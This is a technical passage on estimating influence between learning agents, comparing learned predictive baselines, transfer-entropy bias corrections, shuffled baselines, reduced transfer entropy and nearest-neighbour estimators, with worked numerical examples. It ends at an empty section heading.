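A weak baseline inflates the influence estimate. Suppose an apple appears on the left or the right, the source always goes towards it, and the target goes towards it nine times in ten without ever looking at the source. Given the apple's position, the true influence is zero. The baseline has to infer that position from an image, and it assigns a probability of only 0.7 to the target going towards the apple. The full model also receives the source's action, which reveals the apple's side, and correctly assigns 0.9. The gain is then 0.17 bits, all of it due to the baseline's error. If the baseline had learned nothing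 from the image, the gain would be 0.53 bits, the same as for a target that really copies the source nine times in ten.

These errors can also cancel, so a plausible gain does not show that either model is accurate. Using the same architecture and training data for both models helps keep their errors similar but does not make them equal.

The investigator can guarantee the direction of the error by averaging the full model's predictions over the source's possible actions, as in the calculation of implied influence, instead of training a separate baseline. If the weights are the source's true probabilities in that situation, the baseline's error can't exceed the full model's, because averaging both the true and the predicted distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The expected gain is then at most the true influence. In the apple example, the source's action is certain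 once the apple's position is known, so the average equals the full model's own prediction and the gain is correctly zero. An agent measuring its own influence knows these weights from its policy, but an outside auditor has to estimate them.

### Actions that the source rarely takes

A model's average error can be small even when it has learned almost nothing about the source's effect. For example, the earlier source that picks A 99% of the time has an influence of 0.025 bits. Nearly all of that influence comes from the steps where it picks B, but a network trained on 1,000 steps gets only about 10 examples of the response to B.

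Suppose the network has learned the response to A correctly and estimates the response to B from ten cases. With probability 0.35, the target copies all ten, and a model fitted to these counts gives each B step an influence of 3.20 bits. The correct value is 2.44 bits, which the model gives if the target copies nine. It gives 1.89 bits if the target copies eight and 1.43 if it copies seven. An agent rewarded for influence would therefore receive quite different rewards for the same action, depending on luck in the training data.

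The data may contain only ten examples of B, spread over many different situations. If the target responds differently in ten equally common situations, the network has on average one example of B for each. The probability that a given situation has no example is 0.37. The network's prediction for B in that situation is then extrapolated from other situations or from the response to A.

Cross-entropy training also does little to correct such guesses, because the weaker the influence, the less learning it reduces the loss. A network that ignores the source and always predicts the target's overall probabilities implies zero influence, yet its average loss is only 0.025 bits above the lowest possible. This difference equals the true influence and is easy to miss in a training curve.

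Held-out data also contain too few B steps. With 1,000 held-out steps and two perfect models, the predictive gain has a standard error of 0.010 bits, or 40% of the influence it is supposed to measure. Nearly all of this variation comes from the ten or so B steps.

In *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020) studied how much such errors affect planning. They define influence as the effect of the rest of a system on one agent, expressed as a probability distribution over outside events given what the agent has observed. In one example, a rover on another planet must predict whether a satellite will send it a route. The agent collects data by acting at random, trains a recurrent network on it with cross-entropy loss, and plans with the network's predictions.

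They prove that planning with an imperfect predictor costs the agent at most

2h²R √(2D)

in total reward, where h is the number of steps, R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step, and D is the largest KL divergence, in nats, between the true and predicted distributions for any history the agent might observe. The bound shrinks to zero as the predictions become perfect, but it is very loose. With ten steps, rewards between −1 and 1, and a worst error of 0.01 nats, it allows a loss of 28, although no policy can lose more than 20. The version of the bound based on test data also requires samples of every possible history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with time.

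Cross-entropy training reduces the average error, but the bound depends on the maximum error. Congeduti and colleagues argue that a low average implies a low maximum in many problems, and in their simulations of the rover, a traffic network and a pair of firefighters, better average predictions went with better decisions. The argument fails for B, which is rarely chosen. A network that predicts the same response to B as to A has an average error of only 0.025 bits, but its error after B is 2.54 bits. Congeduti and colleagues collected their data with a random policy, which makes this problem less likely because it tries every action often.

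### Improving the coverage

The most direct remedy is for the source to take rare actions more often during data collection. If the source acts at random in 10% of steps, the share of B rises from 1% to 5.9%, which gives about 59 examples in 1,000 steps. The standard error of the learned probability of copying B falls from 0.095 to 0.039. Random actions also help separate the source's effect from the effects of shared causes. In the apple example, the source's ordinary behaviour provides no evidence about how the target would respond if the source walked away from the apple.

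Exploration changes the quantity being estimated unless the investigator corrects for it. Because B is now more common, the mutual information in the exploratory data is 0.13 bits instead of 0.025. To estimate the influence of the source's usual behaviour, the investigator has to use the source's usual action probabilities both in the average prediction and in the average over steps. Exploration also reduces the source's reward, and an auditor who has only old records can't use it.

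Another option is to pool data from several targets. If the targets respond to B in similar ways, a single network that predicts all of them can learn that response from any of them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one network models all the other agents and receives a learned label for each, so that it can represent differences between them.

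Masking similarly lets one model cover many combinations of sources and targets. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) divide a team into two groups and estimate how much one group's actions depend on the other's. A team of eight can be divided in 127 ways, so training a separate model for each would be impractical. They instead train a single network that takes the team's history and its joint action, with one group's entries set to zero, and learns to fill in the missing actions. They measure influence as the KL divergence between the network's predictions with and without the other group's actions.

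The same idea can provide the baseline for a predictive gain. If one network predicts both with and without the source's action, a weakness such as poor image processing affects both predictions and partly cancels out. The network must also be trained on examples with the source's action masked, because otherwise the masked input is unlike its training data and the baseline may be poor.

Lee and colleagues use their estimates to build an attack that picks the actions with the least influence on the other group, then train teams to withstand it. In a simulated battle with three soldiers on each side, a standard team won 96% of the time without interference and never won under the attack. This suggests that the estimates helped identify disruptive actions. However, the attack also hid parts of what agents saw, and a win rate does not measure how accurate the influence estimates are.

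An ensemble, in which several networks train on different resamples of the data, can show where the predictions are unreliable. If the networks' predictions match for A but differ for B, the investigator knows that the answer for B is based on too few examples. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained without any examples of B may all give the same wrong answer. Averaging the networks' predictions before computing the influence is better than averaging their influence estimates. For a target that ignores the source, one network might learn a copying probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Each implies 0.03 bits of influence, but their average of 0.5 implies none.

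### Learned models compared with actual policies

Lin and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison between learned models and actual policies. In their game, a donor sees another agent's reputation and decides how much to give. The recipient gains more than the donor gives up, and then rates the donor, which affects how others treat the donor later. An agent's choices therefore influence its future rewards through other agents' ratings and donations.

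The learning agent models each of the other agents with two networks, one for how that agent gives and one for how it rates, and fits them using only its own past interactions with that agent. It then chains the networks to calculate how a small change in its policy would affect its later rewards. Influence here is a derivative, the rate at which a later action or rating changes with the learning agent's parameters, rather than a KL divergence.

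In a test where the agent had to learn both whom to help and how to rate others, it reached 99% of the reward expected under full cooperation, with or without access to the others' actual policies. Agents trained by standard methods that learn from sampled rewards ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

This is good evidence that a learned model can replace the actual policy for choosing actions, at least in a simple setting. The other agents followed fixed, smooth rules with only a few numerical inputs, and their actions could take any value between 0 and 1, so a network could estimate cases it had not seen from similar ones. The comparison is also between rewards, not influence estimates. An agent that follows a derivative may still improve when the derivative's size is wrong, as long as its direction is right, but an audit that reports influence in bits needs the size to be accurate.

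Lin and colleagues checked a derivative in a small three-agent example. They calculated 0.01003, and got 0.01013 when they changed the parameter slightly and reran the game. This confirms the calculation, but the example used the agents' actual networks, so it doesn't show how accurate the derivative would be with learned ones. Measuring that would require calculating the derivative with both the actual and the learned networks on the same steps. Anyone with centralized access in a simulation could do this before relying on the learned model elsewhere.

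Congeduti, Rocchetta and Oliehoek (2025), in *Influence Learning in Complex Systems*, trained predictors of outside influence in several realistic domains and found that the task was often manageable even when the system was large and complex. Predictors trained on short trajectories remained accurate over much longer ones, which is encouraging for investigators who can run only short simulations. But the short trajectories must still contain the responses that matter. If the source almost never plays B, records of its ordinary behaviour will contain few examples of B per thousand steps, whatever their length.

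### When the target keeps learning

All of this assumes that the target's policy stays the same while the network learns it. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues note that this is the usual assumption in research on opponent modelling, where opponents come from a fixed set of unchanging policies. Other work deals with opponents that change between episodes. In Jaques and colleagues' experiment, however, all five agents were learning at once, so each predictor had to model four changing policies.

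A learned model can imply influence that no longer exists if the target's behaviour has changed since training. Suppose the target used to copy nine times in ten and now picks at random. A network fitted to the old behaviour still implies 0.53 bits of influence. Its predictive gain on old held-out steps is also 0.53 bits, so the two estimates match even though the influence is now zero. On new steps the gain is −0.74 bits, which shows that the model is out of date. Held-out data should therefore come from after the training period, not from a random sample of the whole record.

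Training only on recent steps reduces this lag but leaves fewer examples. That may be acceptable for common actions. But if the source takes an action once in a hundred steps, a window of 200 steps contains about two examples of it. A window of 5,000 steps contains about 50, but many of them may show how the target used to respond. The network's predictions are therefore likely to be most out of date for the rarest actions.

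In principle, a model could also predict how the other agent learns. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek point out that a policy can depend on an agent's whole history, so a fixed policy can include a learning algorithm. A network that received the complete history could then treat its prediction target as fixed. But that history would cover all of training, and the network would need many such histories to learn from.

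Lin and colleagues instead alternate between the two tasks. Their agent collects a batch of real games, updates its models of the others, and then freezes those models while it improves its own policy. Freezing the models gives the agent a stable problem to solve, but if the others are also learning, the models become more outdated with every real game played before the next update. The other agents in their experiments did not learn, so the results do not show how often the models would need updating if they did.

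## How much influence does a short record report when there is none?

On a short record of discrete actions, the plug-in estimator, which calculates probabilities from counts, gives a positive estimate of influence even between agents that ignore each other. The size of that estimate depends mainly on the number of possible actions and on how much history the auditor includes.

### Why unrelated agents look related

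Suppose two agents choose between A and B by tossing separate fair coins for 100 steps. The source picks A 51 times and B 49 times. The target picks A in 28 of the 51 steps where the source picks A (55%) and in 22 of the 49 where the source picks B (45%). The plug-in estimate of the mutual information between their choices is 0.005 nats, although the true value is zero.

Such an imbalance is typical. The estimate can never be negative, and with groups of 51 and 49 steps, it is zero only if the target makes the same choice at every step.

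*Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (2018) attributes the bias to the concavity of the entropy function, which means that errors in the estimated probabilities lower the estimated entropy on average. For instance, a fair coin has the highest entropy a coin can have, so any observed frequency other than one half gives a lower estimate.

Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies: the uncertainty about the target's next action given its own past, and the uncertainty given both agents' pasts. Both estimates are too low, but the second is too low by more because it divides the same record into more groups, with fewer examples in each. Their difference is therefore too high.

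### The size of the bias

Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, worked out how large this error is. They compare two models of the target's next action. In one, the probabilities depend only on the target's own history. In the other, the full model, they depend on both agents' histories. If the observed frequencies supply the probabilities in both models, the plug-in estimate is

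T̂ = (1/N) ln( L_full / L_own )

where N is the number of steps and each L is the probability that a model gives to the target's recorded actions. This is the predictive gain from the previous section, calculated on the same steps that fitted the models. It can't be negative, because the full model contains the other as a special case and so fits at least as well.

When there is no influence and the record is long, 2N·T̂ approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The mean of that distribution is its number of degrees of freedom, which here is the number of extra probabilities in the full model. Let the target have a actions and the source b, with history lengths l for the target and k for the source. For each history, a model has a − 1 free probabilities, since they must sum to 1. The target's own past has aˡ possible histories, and the two pasts together have aˡbᵏ. The average estimate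 in the absence of influence is therefore

bias ≈ aˡ (a − 1)(bᵏ − 1) / 2N nats.

Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, obtains the same expression from the expected entropies of random counts.

For two agents with five actions each, one step of history and 1,000 steps of data, the bias is 5 × 4 × 4 / 2,000 = 0.04 nats. The chi-square distribution gives a standard deviation of only about 0.006 nats. An auditor who repeated the experiment ten times would therefore get ten similar estimates, all too high, and might take their agreement as confirmation that the influence is real.

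*Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou, 2015) proves related results for directed information, which also counts the source's action in the current step. The proofs assume a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on a fixed number of past steps. Without influence, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With influence, it generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and no estimator can do better. Counting the current action is natural in a game where the source moves first, but in the five-action example it raises the number of source histories from 5 to 25 and the bias to 0.24 nats.

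The bias hardly matters when influence is strong and there are few possible actions. For example, if the target copies a two-action source nine times in ten, the true value is 0.37 nats. Over 1,000 steps, the estimate scatters by about 0.02 nats, while the bias is 0.001 nats. The bias matters most when influence is weak and there are many possible actions.

### How much history to include

An auditor who includes too little of the target's history may attribute to the source behavior that the target's own past explains. Suppose the target repeats its action from two steps ago nine times in ten, and the source copies the target one step late. The source has no effect on the target, but its last action matches the target's action from two steps ago. With one step of target history, the transfer entropy from source to target is therefore 0.37 nats, the same as for a target that really copies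 the source nine times in ten. With two steps of target history, it is zero. A longer record does not correct this error, because the error is in the quantity being estimated.

The error can remain even if the history is long enough to describe the two agents together. *Directed Information* (2026), a survey of estimation methods, explains that two agents can jointly form a Markov chain with a short memory while the target on its own has a much longer memory. The influence calculated from the shortened histories is then an upper bound on the true influence. The alternating source described earlier is an example.

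A longer history reduces this error, but as *Renyi's information transfer between financial time series* (2011) points out, a finite record limits how much history the auditor can include. With two steps of history for each agent, the bias formula gives 25 × 4 × 24 / 2,000 = 1.2 nats, but by then it no longer applies. There are 3,125 combinations of histories and next actions, and only about 1,000 steps to fill them. The table compares the formula with the average plug-in estimate for two independent agents that choose uniformly among five actions for 1,000 steps:

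| Steps of history for each agent | Formula (nats) | Average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 780 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 19,525 | 0.2 |

The largest possible value is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, so with three steps of history, two unrelated agents appear to be closely linked. With longer histories the estimate falls, but only because most of the target's own histories then occur just once in the short record. Each seems to determine the next action perfectly, so adding the source's history cannot improve the prediction.

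Lee (2024), in *Identifying Influential and Vulnerable Nodes in Interaction Networks*, found this collapse in real data on 879 types of mouth bacteria over 226 days. The estimated transfer entropy from each type to all the others together was zero. In a small example with four transitions, a source determined a target's next state, and the estimate was correctly 1 bit. Adding one unrelated on-off variable to the target reduced the estimate to zero.

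Treating several agents as one source has the opposite effect. Four agents with five actions each have 625 possible joint actions, and with a single step of history, 1,000 steps of unrelated behaviour give an estimate of about 1.4 nats. To reduce this error, Lee keeps only the sources with a statistically significant link to the target, then estimates their joint influence. In simulations with six irrelevant variables, this brought the false influence on an unaffected agent below 0.1 bits after about 100 steps.

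Barnett and Bossomaier suggest choosing the history length with standard criteria that weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters. In the five-action example, including a second step of the target's own past adds 80 probabilities to the model. Under the Akaike criterion, this is justified if it improves the fit by more than 0.08 nats per step. The stricter Bayesian criterion requires 0.28. Choosing the length that gives the largest transfer entropy would be a mistake, because it favours the length with the most bias.

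The history can vary in length. Context-tree methods, which *Directed Information* also covers, combine predictions from shorter and longer histories and give more weight to those that predict well. This helps if, say, the target usually responds to the last action but sometimes follows a longer routine.

Theory offers little support for using long histories with short records. A theorem in the same survey that covers agents with unlimited memory allows the history length to grow only with the logarithm of the record length. For two agents with five actions each, a record of 1,000 steps allows one step of history, and two steps of history require a record of more than 390,000 steps. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so shorter records may be enough, but the table suggests that 1,000 steps are far too few.

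### When neighbouring steps are alike

So far N has been the number of time steps, but a step that closely resembles the one before it adds little new evidence. For example, suppose two agents ignore each other and each repeats its last action, A or B, 95% of the time. In 1,000 steps, each switches only about 50 times. Their long runs of As and Bs overlap by chance, which looks like coordination.

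The estimated mutual information between their simultaneous actions averages about 0.005 nats, roughly ten times the bias for independent steps. If r is the correlation between an agent's successive actions, here 0.9, the effective number of steps is

N (1 − r²) / (1 + r²),

or about 105 instead of 1,000.

Transfer entropy avoids most of this problem if the auditor includes enough of the target's history. Once the target's last action is known, only whether it switches remains uncertain. In this example each switch is independent of earlier ones, so the bias is the usual 0.001 nats. But if the target's behaviour also depends on actions earlier than the included history, the part left unexplained is still correlated over time, and a slowly changing source can again seem to predict it.

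General guarantees for correlated records are very conservative. *Directed Information* gives an error bound that depends on how quickly the agents' starting point stops affecting their behavior. If every joint state has at least a fraction λ of its long-run probability after d steps, wherever the agents began, the bound weakens roughly as if the record were shorter by a factor of (d/λ)². For the two repetitive agents, this factor is more than 600, while the actual factor for mutual information is about 10.

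*Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* shows that bias is harder to control than scatter. It proves that estimates stay close to their own average using one assumption about how the past's effect on the process fades. Proving that they are also close to the true value takes two more assumptions, that dependence on the past fades exponentially and that every action keeps some minimum probability in every situation. Trained agents may well violate the minimum-probability assumption, since a policy can settle on a single action in a given situation.

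The auditor could thin the record, keeping perhaps every twentieth step, so that the remaining steps are nearly independent. But thinning also removes the immediate responses that transfer entropy is supposed to detect. In simulations with continuous data, Das and ten Wolde found that the estimate fell as the retained steps got further apart.

### Correcting for the number of combinations

The most direct correction is to subtract the expected bias. The Miller–Madow correction does this for each entropy in the calculation by adding (m − 1)/2N nats, where m is the number of possible outcomes and N is the number of samples. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) describes a version for conditional entropies and notes that the correction requires N to be at least m, and that the investigator usually doesn't know m. The number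 of outcomes in the record is only a lower bound on m.

In the five-action example, where the true influence is zero, the correction removes almost all the bias with one step of history but fails with two. The average two-step estimate is 0.9 nats before correction. If the auditor counts all possible combinations, the correction subtracts 1.2 nats and leaves about −0.3. If the auditor counts only the combinations in the record, the correction subtracts 0.13 nats and leaves about 0.8.

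An auditor should also check whether the software applies any correction. *JIDT* (2014), which describes the toolkit that Lee later used, says that corrections for discrete data had been published but were not yet in the toolkit.

The bias can also be estimated from the record itself. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) calculates transfer entropy on four or five fractions of the data, resampling each 10 to 20 times, then fits a quadratic curve in 1/N and extrapolates to an infinite record. This avoids counting outcomes, but it works only if the estimate already falls smoothly as the record grows. With four or five steps of history in the table above, more data would at first raise the estimate, so the extrapolation would go in the wrong direction.

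### Subtracting a shuffled baseline

Marschinski and Kantz introduced another correction, effective transfer entropy, in *Analysing the information flow between financial time series* (2002). The auditor shuffles the source's actions to destroy any link to the target, then recalculates transfer entropy. Behrendt, Dimpfl and colleagues repeat this many times and subtract the average from the original estimate, as they describe in *RTransferEntropy*, a guide to their software package. They reason that the shuffled value would be zero in an infinite record, so any other value must be due to bias.

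The method is still in use. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (Tabachová, Jizba and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a generalized form of transfer entropy for continuous data. In a simple linear system, the corrected estimates closely matched the theoretical values, but the simulations had 100,000 steps, far more than most records of agents contain.

The shuffled data must have the same bias as the original, and often they do not. In *Reducing the Bias of Causality Measures*, Papana, Kugiumtzis and Larsson (2011) object that shuffling also destroys the source's own dynamics. Suppose a source with five actions repeats its last one 90% of the time, and the auditor includes two steps of the source's history and one of the target's. Most source histories are then repetitions such as AA or BB, and the bias over 1,000 steps is about 0.16 nats. After shuffling,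 all 25 two-step histories are equally common, and the baseline is about 0.29 nats. Subtracting it gives −0.13 nats for agents with no link, and would hide a weak influence.

Papana and colleagues shuffle whole histories instead of single actions. In the example, this keeps AA as common as it was and gives the correct baseline of 0.16 nats. But shuffling still loses the order of the histories, so it can't reproduce the extra bias that occurs when both agents change slowly. Behrendt and colleagues preserve some of that order by rearranging blocks of consecutive steps, but they use the blocks for significance tests and not for the correction.

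A baseline that is exactly right for unrelated agents can be wrong when there is real influence. If the source's action completely determines the target's, the estimated uncertainty about the target's action given both pasts is correctly zero and adds no upward bias. The shuffled baseline is still positive, so subtracting it lowers an estimate that was already correct or slightly low.

### Kirkley's reduced transfer entropy

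Kirkley starts from a coding problem in which a sender transmits the target's actions to a receiver who already knows the histories. The sender first transmits a table of how often each action followed each history, and then the order in which the actions occurred. Ordinary transfer entropy doesn't count the length of the table. Including the source's past shortens the description of the order but lengthens the table. Reduced transfer entropy is the resulting reduction in the message's total length, per step.

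For the coin-tossing agents, a sender without the source must state how many of the target's 100 actions were A. There are 101 possibilities, so this takes ln 101 = 4.62 nats. Stating the order takes another 66.78 nats, for a total of 71.40. With the source, the sender must state the number of As in each of the groups of 51 and 49 steps. There are 52 × 50 = 2,600 possibilities, so this takes 7.86 nats, and the order takes another 64.45. The total is 72.31 nats, which is 0.91 more than without the source. The reduced value is therefore −0.009 nats per step, compared with the plug-in estimate of 0.005.

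For transfer entropy, the table has one row for each history. If a history occurred *n* times and the target has *a* possible actions, the number of possible rows for that history is the binomial coefficient C(*n* + *a* − 1, *a* − 1). The description length of the whole table is the sum of the logarithms of these numbers over all histories.

A negative result means the record does not justify the more complicated table, not that the influence is negative. Kirkley therefore treats any value above zero as significant, without simulations or a chosen significance level.

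The measure is better for deciding whether a link exists than for estimating its strength. For independent agents with five actions, one step of history and 1,000 steps, the average reduced value is about −0.04 nats, about as far below zero as the plug-in estimate is above it. A real influence of 0.02 nats would usually give a negative value too. The amount subtracted per step for the table shrinks as the record grows, so the two measures agree in the long run.

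Kirkley tested ordinary and reduced transfer entropy on artificial sequences with two symbols, using three steps of history. A normalized value of 1 means the source removes all the remaining uncertainty about the target. When noise had destroyed nearly all the dependence, ordinary transfer entropy was still about 0.35 with 100 steps and 0.05 with 1,000. Large sets of symbols caused the same bias in much longer records. With 25 symbols and 10,000 steps, the ordinary measure levelled off at between 0.20 and 0.25 even with one step of history, while the reduced measure removed the bias.

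The choice of method can also change a study's findings. Kirkley used hourly air-quality categories from 18 stations in Hong Kong during April 2025 to determine which stations helped predict others. Of the 306 possible directed links, ordinary transfer entropy found 93 at the 5% level using a permutation test, which compares the estimate with shuffled data. Adjusting for the number of tests left 32. The reduced measure found 20 links, of which 18 were among the 93 and 15 among the 32.

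Nobody knows the correct number of links, so the comparison can't show which method is best. The reduced measure also doesn't always report the fewest links. In records of armed conflict in 37 Nigerian administrative areas, it produced the densest of the three networks, with an average of 2.5 incoming links per area.

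## How do nearest-neighbour estimators work for continuous actions and states?

The positions, velocities and torques of robots, vehicles and simulated bodies almost never repeat exactly. An auditor therefore can't count how often each value occurred without first grouping the values into bins, and no bin width works well.

Wide bins discard information. If the velocities of two agents follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, their mutual information is 0.83 nats, but only 0.28 nats remain if the auditor records just whether each velocity is above or below average. Narrow bins keep more of the information but leave too few examples in each combination. For two unrelated agents that choose positions at random, ten bins per position and one step of history give an average transfer entropy estimate of about 0.5 nats from 1,000 steps of data, although the true value is zero.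 This shortage of examples worsens quickly with longer histories, as Das and ten Wolde point out. With m bins and h steps of history for each agent, there are m²ʰ⁺¹ combinations, or 10 million for ten bins and three steps.

Mutual information is also well defined for continuous variables. It is the value that the binned version approaches as the bins shrink, provided there are enough data to fill them. Nearest-neighbour estimators approximate this value without bins.

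### Density from the distance to a neighbour

Kozachenko and Leonenko published the underlying idea in 1987. Their method measures how large a region around a point must be to contain a fixed number of neighbours, instead of counting the points in a fixed bin. Suppose a record contains 1,000 positions along a track, and the fourth-nearest position to a given one is 2 cm away. The 4 cm interval centred on that position then holds about 4 of the 1,000 positions, so the density there is about 4 / (1,000 × 0.04) = 0.1 per metre. The interval is shorter where data are more plentiful.

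The entropy of a continuous variable is minus the average logarithm of its density. For N points, the estimate is

H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + average of ln V

where V is the volume of the region that reaches from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function. For a whole number n it equals −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is close to ln(n − ½). It replaces the ordinary logarithm because the distance to a neighbour varies by chance, and taking the logarithm of a varying quantity introduces a bias. The correction is exact if the density is constant throughout the region. Most of the method's failures occur when this assumption, known as local uniformity, is wrong.

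### One distance for every space

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) notes that if an auditor estimates the three entropies separately and combines them, their biases are unlikely to cancel. If 1,000 points are spread evenly across the range of one variable, an interval that holds four of them spans 0.4% of the range. With three variables, a cube that holds four points spans 16% of each range. Density varies more across the larger region, so the bias is usually larger.

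Transfer entropy combines four entropies, for spaces that can differ widely in dimension. Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*, warn that errors accumulate when these entropies are estimated separately. Tabachová and colleagues nevertheless estimate four entropies separately for their generalized transfer entropy, and use the shuffled baseline described earlier to reduce the bias.

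Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, measure one distance and use it in every space. For each point, they find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour when both variables count. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y. They then count the points that are closer than ε in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y. Because all the regions have the same width, the volumes cancel and only counts remain:

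I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) ]

This is called the KSG estimator, after its inventors' initials. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) attributes its accuracy to "correlation boosting". The entropy estimates use the same distance, so their errors tend to be correlated and partly cancel when the estimates are subtracted.

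Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that estimates for independent variables scatter randomly around zero. *MIC* (2008) also reports that the estimator seems to be strictly unbiased for independent variables. This is a large advantage over the plug-in estimator, which is always too high on average for independent agents. Slightly negative estimates are therefore normal when there is no influence, and replacing them with zero brings back an upward bias.

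### The conditional version

Kraskov at first proposed computing transfer entropy as a difference between two mutual informations. In 2007, Frenzel and Pompe extended the shared distance to conditional mutual information, so that one estimator does the whole calculation. Let x be the source's past, y the target's next step and z the target's past. For each recorded moment:

1. Find the distance ε to the k-th nearest neighbour when x, y and z all count.
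2. Count the other moments that are closer than ε in z alone. Call this n_z.
3. Count those that are closer than ε in both x and z, n_xz.
4. Count those that are closer than ε in both y and z, n_yz.

The estimate, in nats, is

I(X;Y|Z) ≈ ψ(k) + average of [ ψ(n_z + 1) − ψ(n_xz + 1) − ψ(n_yz + 1) ]

Suppose k is 4 and the counts for one moment are n_z = 40, n_xz = 6 and n_yz = 10. That moment contributes

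ψ(4) + ψ(41) − ψ(7) − ψ(11) = 1.256 + 3.701 − 1.873 − 2.352 = 0.73 nats.

The target's past was similar in 40 other moments, and its next step was also similar in 10 of them (25%). The source's past was similar too in 6 of these 40 moments, and the target's next step was similar in about 4 of those 6 (67%). Knowing the source's past therefore makes the target's next step about 2.67 times as likely, and ln 2.67 is 0.98 nats. The digamma functions reduce this to 0.73 because the counts are small.

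The estimate is an average over moments in time, so an auditor can also look at how much each moment contributes. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics*, ranked exchanges between pairs of Twitter users by their contribution to the measured influence. But each contribution depends on only a few neighbours, so this kind of ranking is much noisier than the average.

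### Choosing k and the scale of the variables

A small k reduces bias by keeping the regions small, while a large k reduces variance. *JIDT* describes the estimator as robust to the choice for k of 4 or more. Das and ten Wolde used 4, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan used 3. Tabachová and colleagues mention a common rule that sets k to √N, or about 32 for 1,000 points, but object that it doesn't account for where the data are dense or sparse.

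*Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (Holmes and Nemenman, 2019) adds a criterion for choosing k, an estimate of the variance and a check for bias. A simple check is to repeat the estimate on halves and quarters of the data. If the average estimate changes by more than the scatter between subsets, the estimate depends on the sample size and is therefore biased.

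The choice of units matters more than the choice of k. Switching from metres to millimetres doesn't change the true mutual information, but it can change which points are nearest neighbours. Suppose one variable is a position spread evenly over 10,000 mm and the other is a torque between 0 and 1 newton-metres. With 1,000 points, the fourth-nearest neighbour is about 20 units away, while all the torques are within 1 unit of each other. Every other point therefore counts as a neighbour in torque, so n_y + 1 = N while n_x + 1 = k, and the KSG formula gives exactly zero whatever the true relationship.

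The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation. This treats a difference of one standard deviation as equally large in every variable, which is still a choice the auditor makes. For example, a robot's gripper might respond to movements of a few millimetres in an arm that swings through a metre, and this scaling would hide that response.

### Neighbours in time

A robot arm recorded 100 times a second barely moves between recordings, so the nearest neighbours of a moment are usually the moments just before and after it, rather than other times when the arm returned to a similar position. Along such a short stretch, the position of one arm predicts the position of any other moving arm, so two unrelated arms can appear linked.

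To avoid this, the auditor excludes neighbours that are close in time. Das and ten Wolde excluded those within the system's relaxation time, which is roughly how long its earlier state continues to affect its current one. The exclusion removes false neighbours but does not add independent evidence. If an arm's position affects its later positions for ten seconds, a ten-minute record with 60,000 steps contains only about 60 nearly independent moments.

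If the auditor can run the agents many times, a better solution is the method of Wollstadt and colleagues, which looks for neighbours across repetitions at the same time step instead of along one record. The agents' behaviour can then change during a run, as long as every repetition follows the same probabilities, and the result shows how influence changes over time. This suits simulated agents that the auditor can restart from a saved copy, but it takes a lot of computing. Wollstadt and colleagues estimated that analysing one experimental condition with 15 people would take 8,200 hours on ordinary processors. Their version for graphics cards is about 50 times faster.

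Fast recording also makes histories long. At 100 steps per second, a robot that responds after 0.2 seconds is responding to an action 20 steps back, and a history that includes every step in between has 20 variables. Wollstadt and colleagues use a short source history that starts at an assumed delay. They try several delays and choose the one with the highest estimate, because true transfer entropy is highest at the correct delay. Every candidate uses the same number of variables, so this search does not favour long histories. However, the largest of several noisy estimates still tends to be too high.

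### Many dimensions

Each extra step of history adds a dimension for every variable it includes. The table shows what happens if the data fill the space evenly, each agent has one variable and k is 4:

| Steps of history for each agent | Dimensions | Width of the region with 1,000 points | Points for a width of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16% of the range | 4,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 45% | 40 million |
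| 5 | 11 | 61% | 400 billion |

With three steps of history, the nearest neighbours may differ by almost a quarter of every variable's range, so the estimator may compare points in time that have little in common.

Very long histories can push the estimate towards zero. If the target's past has so many dimensions that it alone determines which moments are near, the same three moments are closer than the fourth neighbour in every space. All the counts are then 3, so the contribution is ψ(4) + ψ(4) − ψ(4) − ψ(4) = 0. The plug-in estimate also fell with long histories, for a similar reason.

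Nearest-neighbour estimates can be fairly accurate in hundreds of dimensions if most of those dimensions contain only weak noise. Ver Steeg and Galstyan started with three related normal variables whose conditional mutual information was 0.357 nats, then added 149 variables to each, containing only independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With fewer than 400 samples in 450 dimensions, the estimate was only slightly too low. Across the added variables, the largest difference between two samples is typically about 0.23, while the original variables have standard deviations between 1.4 and 2, so the noise sets a minimum distance between samples but doesn't hide the relationship. With enough noise, the estimate would fall to zero.

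How well the estimator works depends on how many directions the data vary in substantially. If a walking robot with 20 joints mostly repeats a few patterns of movement, the estimator may work on all 20 joint angles. An auditor should check this on the actual data, since the same robot may move quite differently while it is still learning.

### Strong dependence

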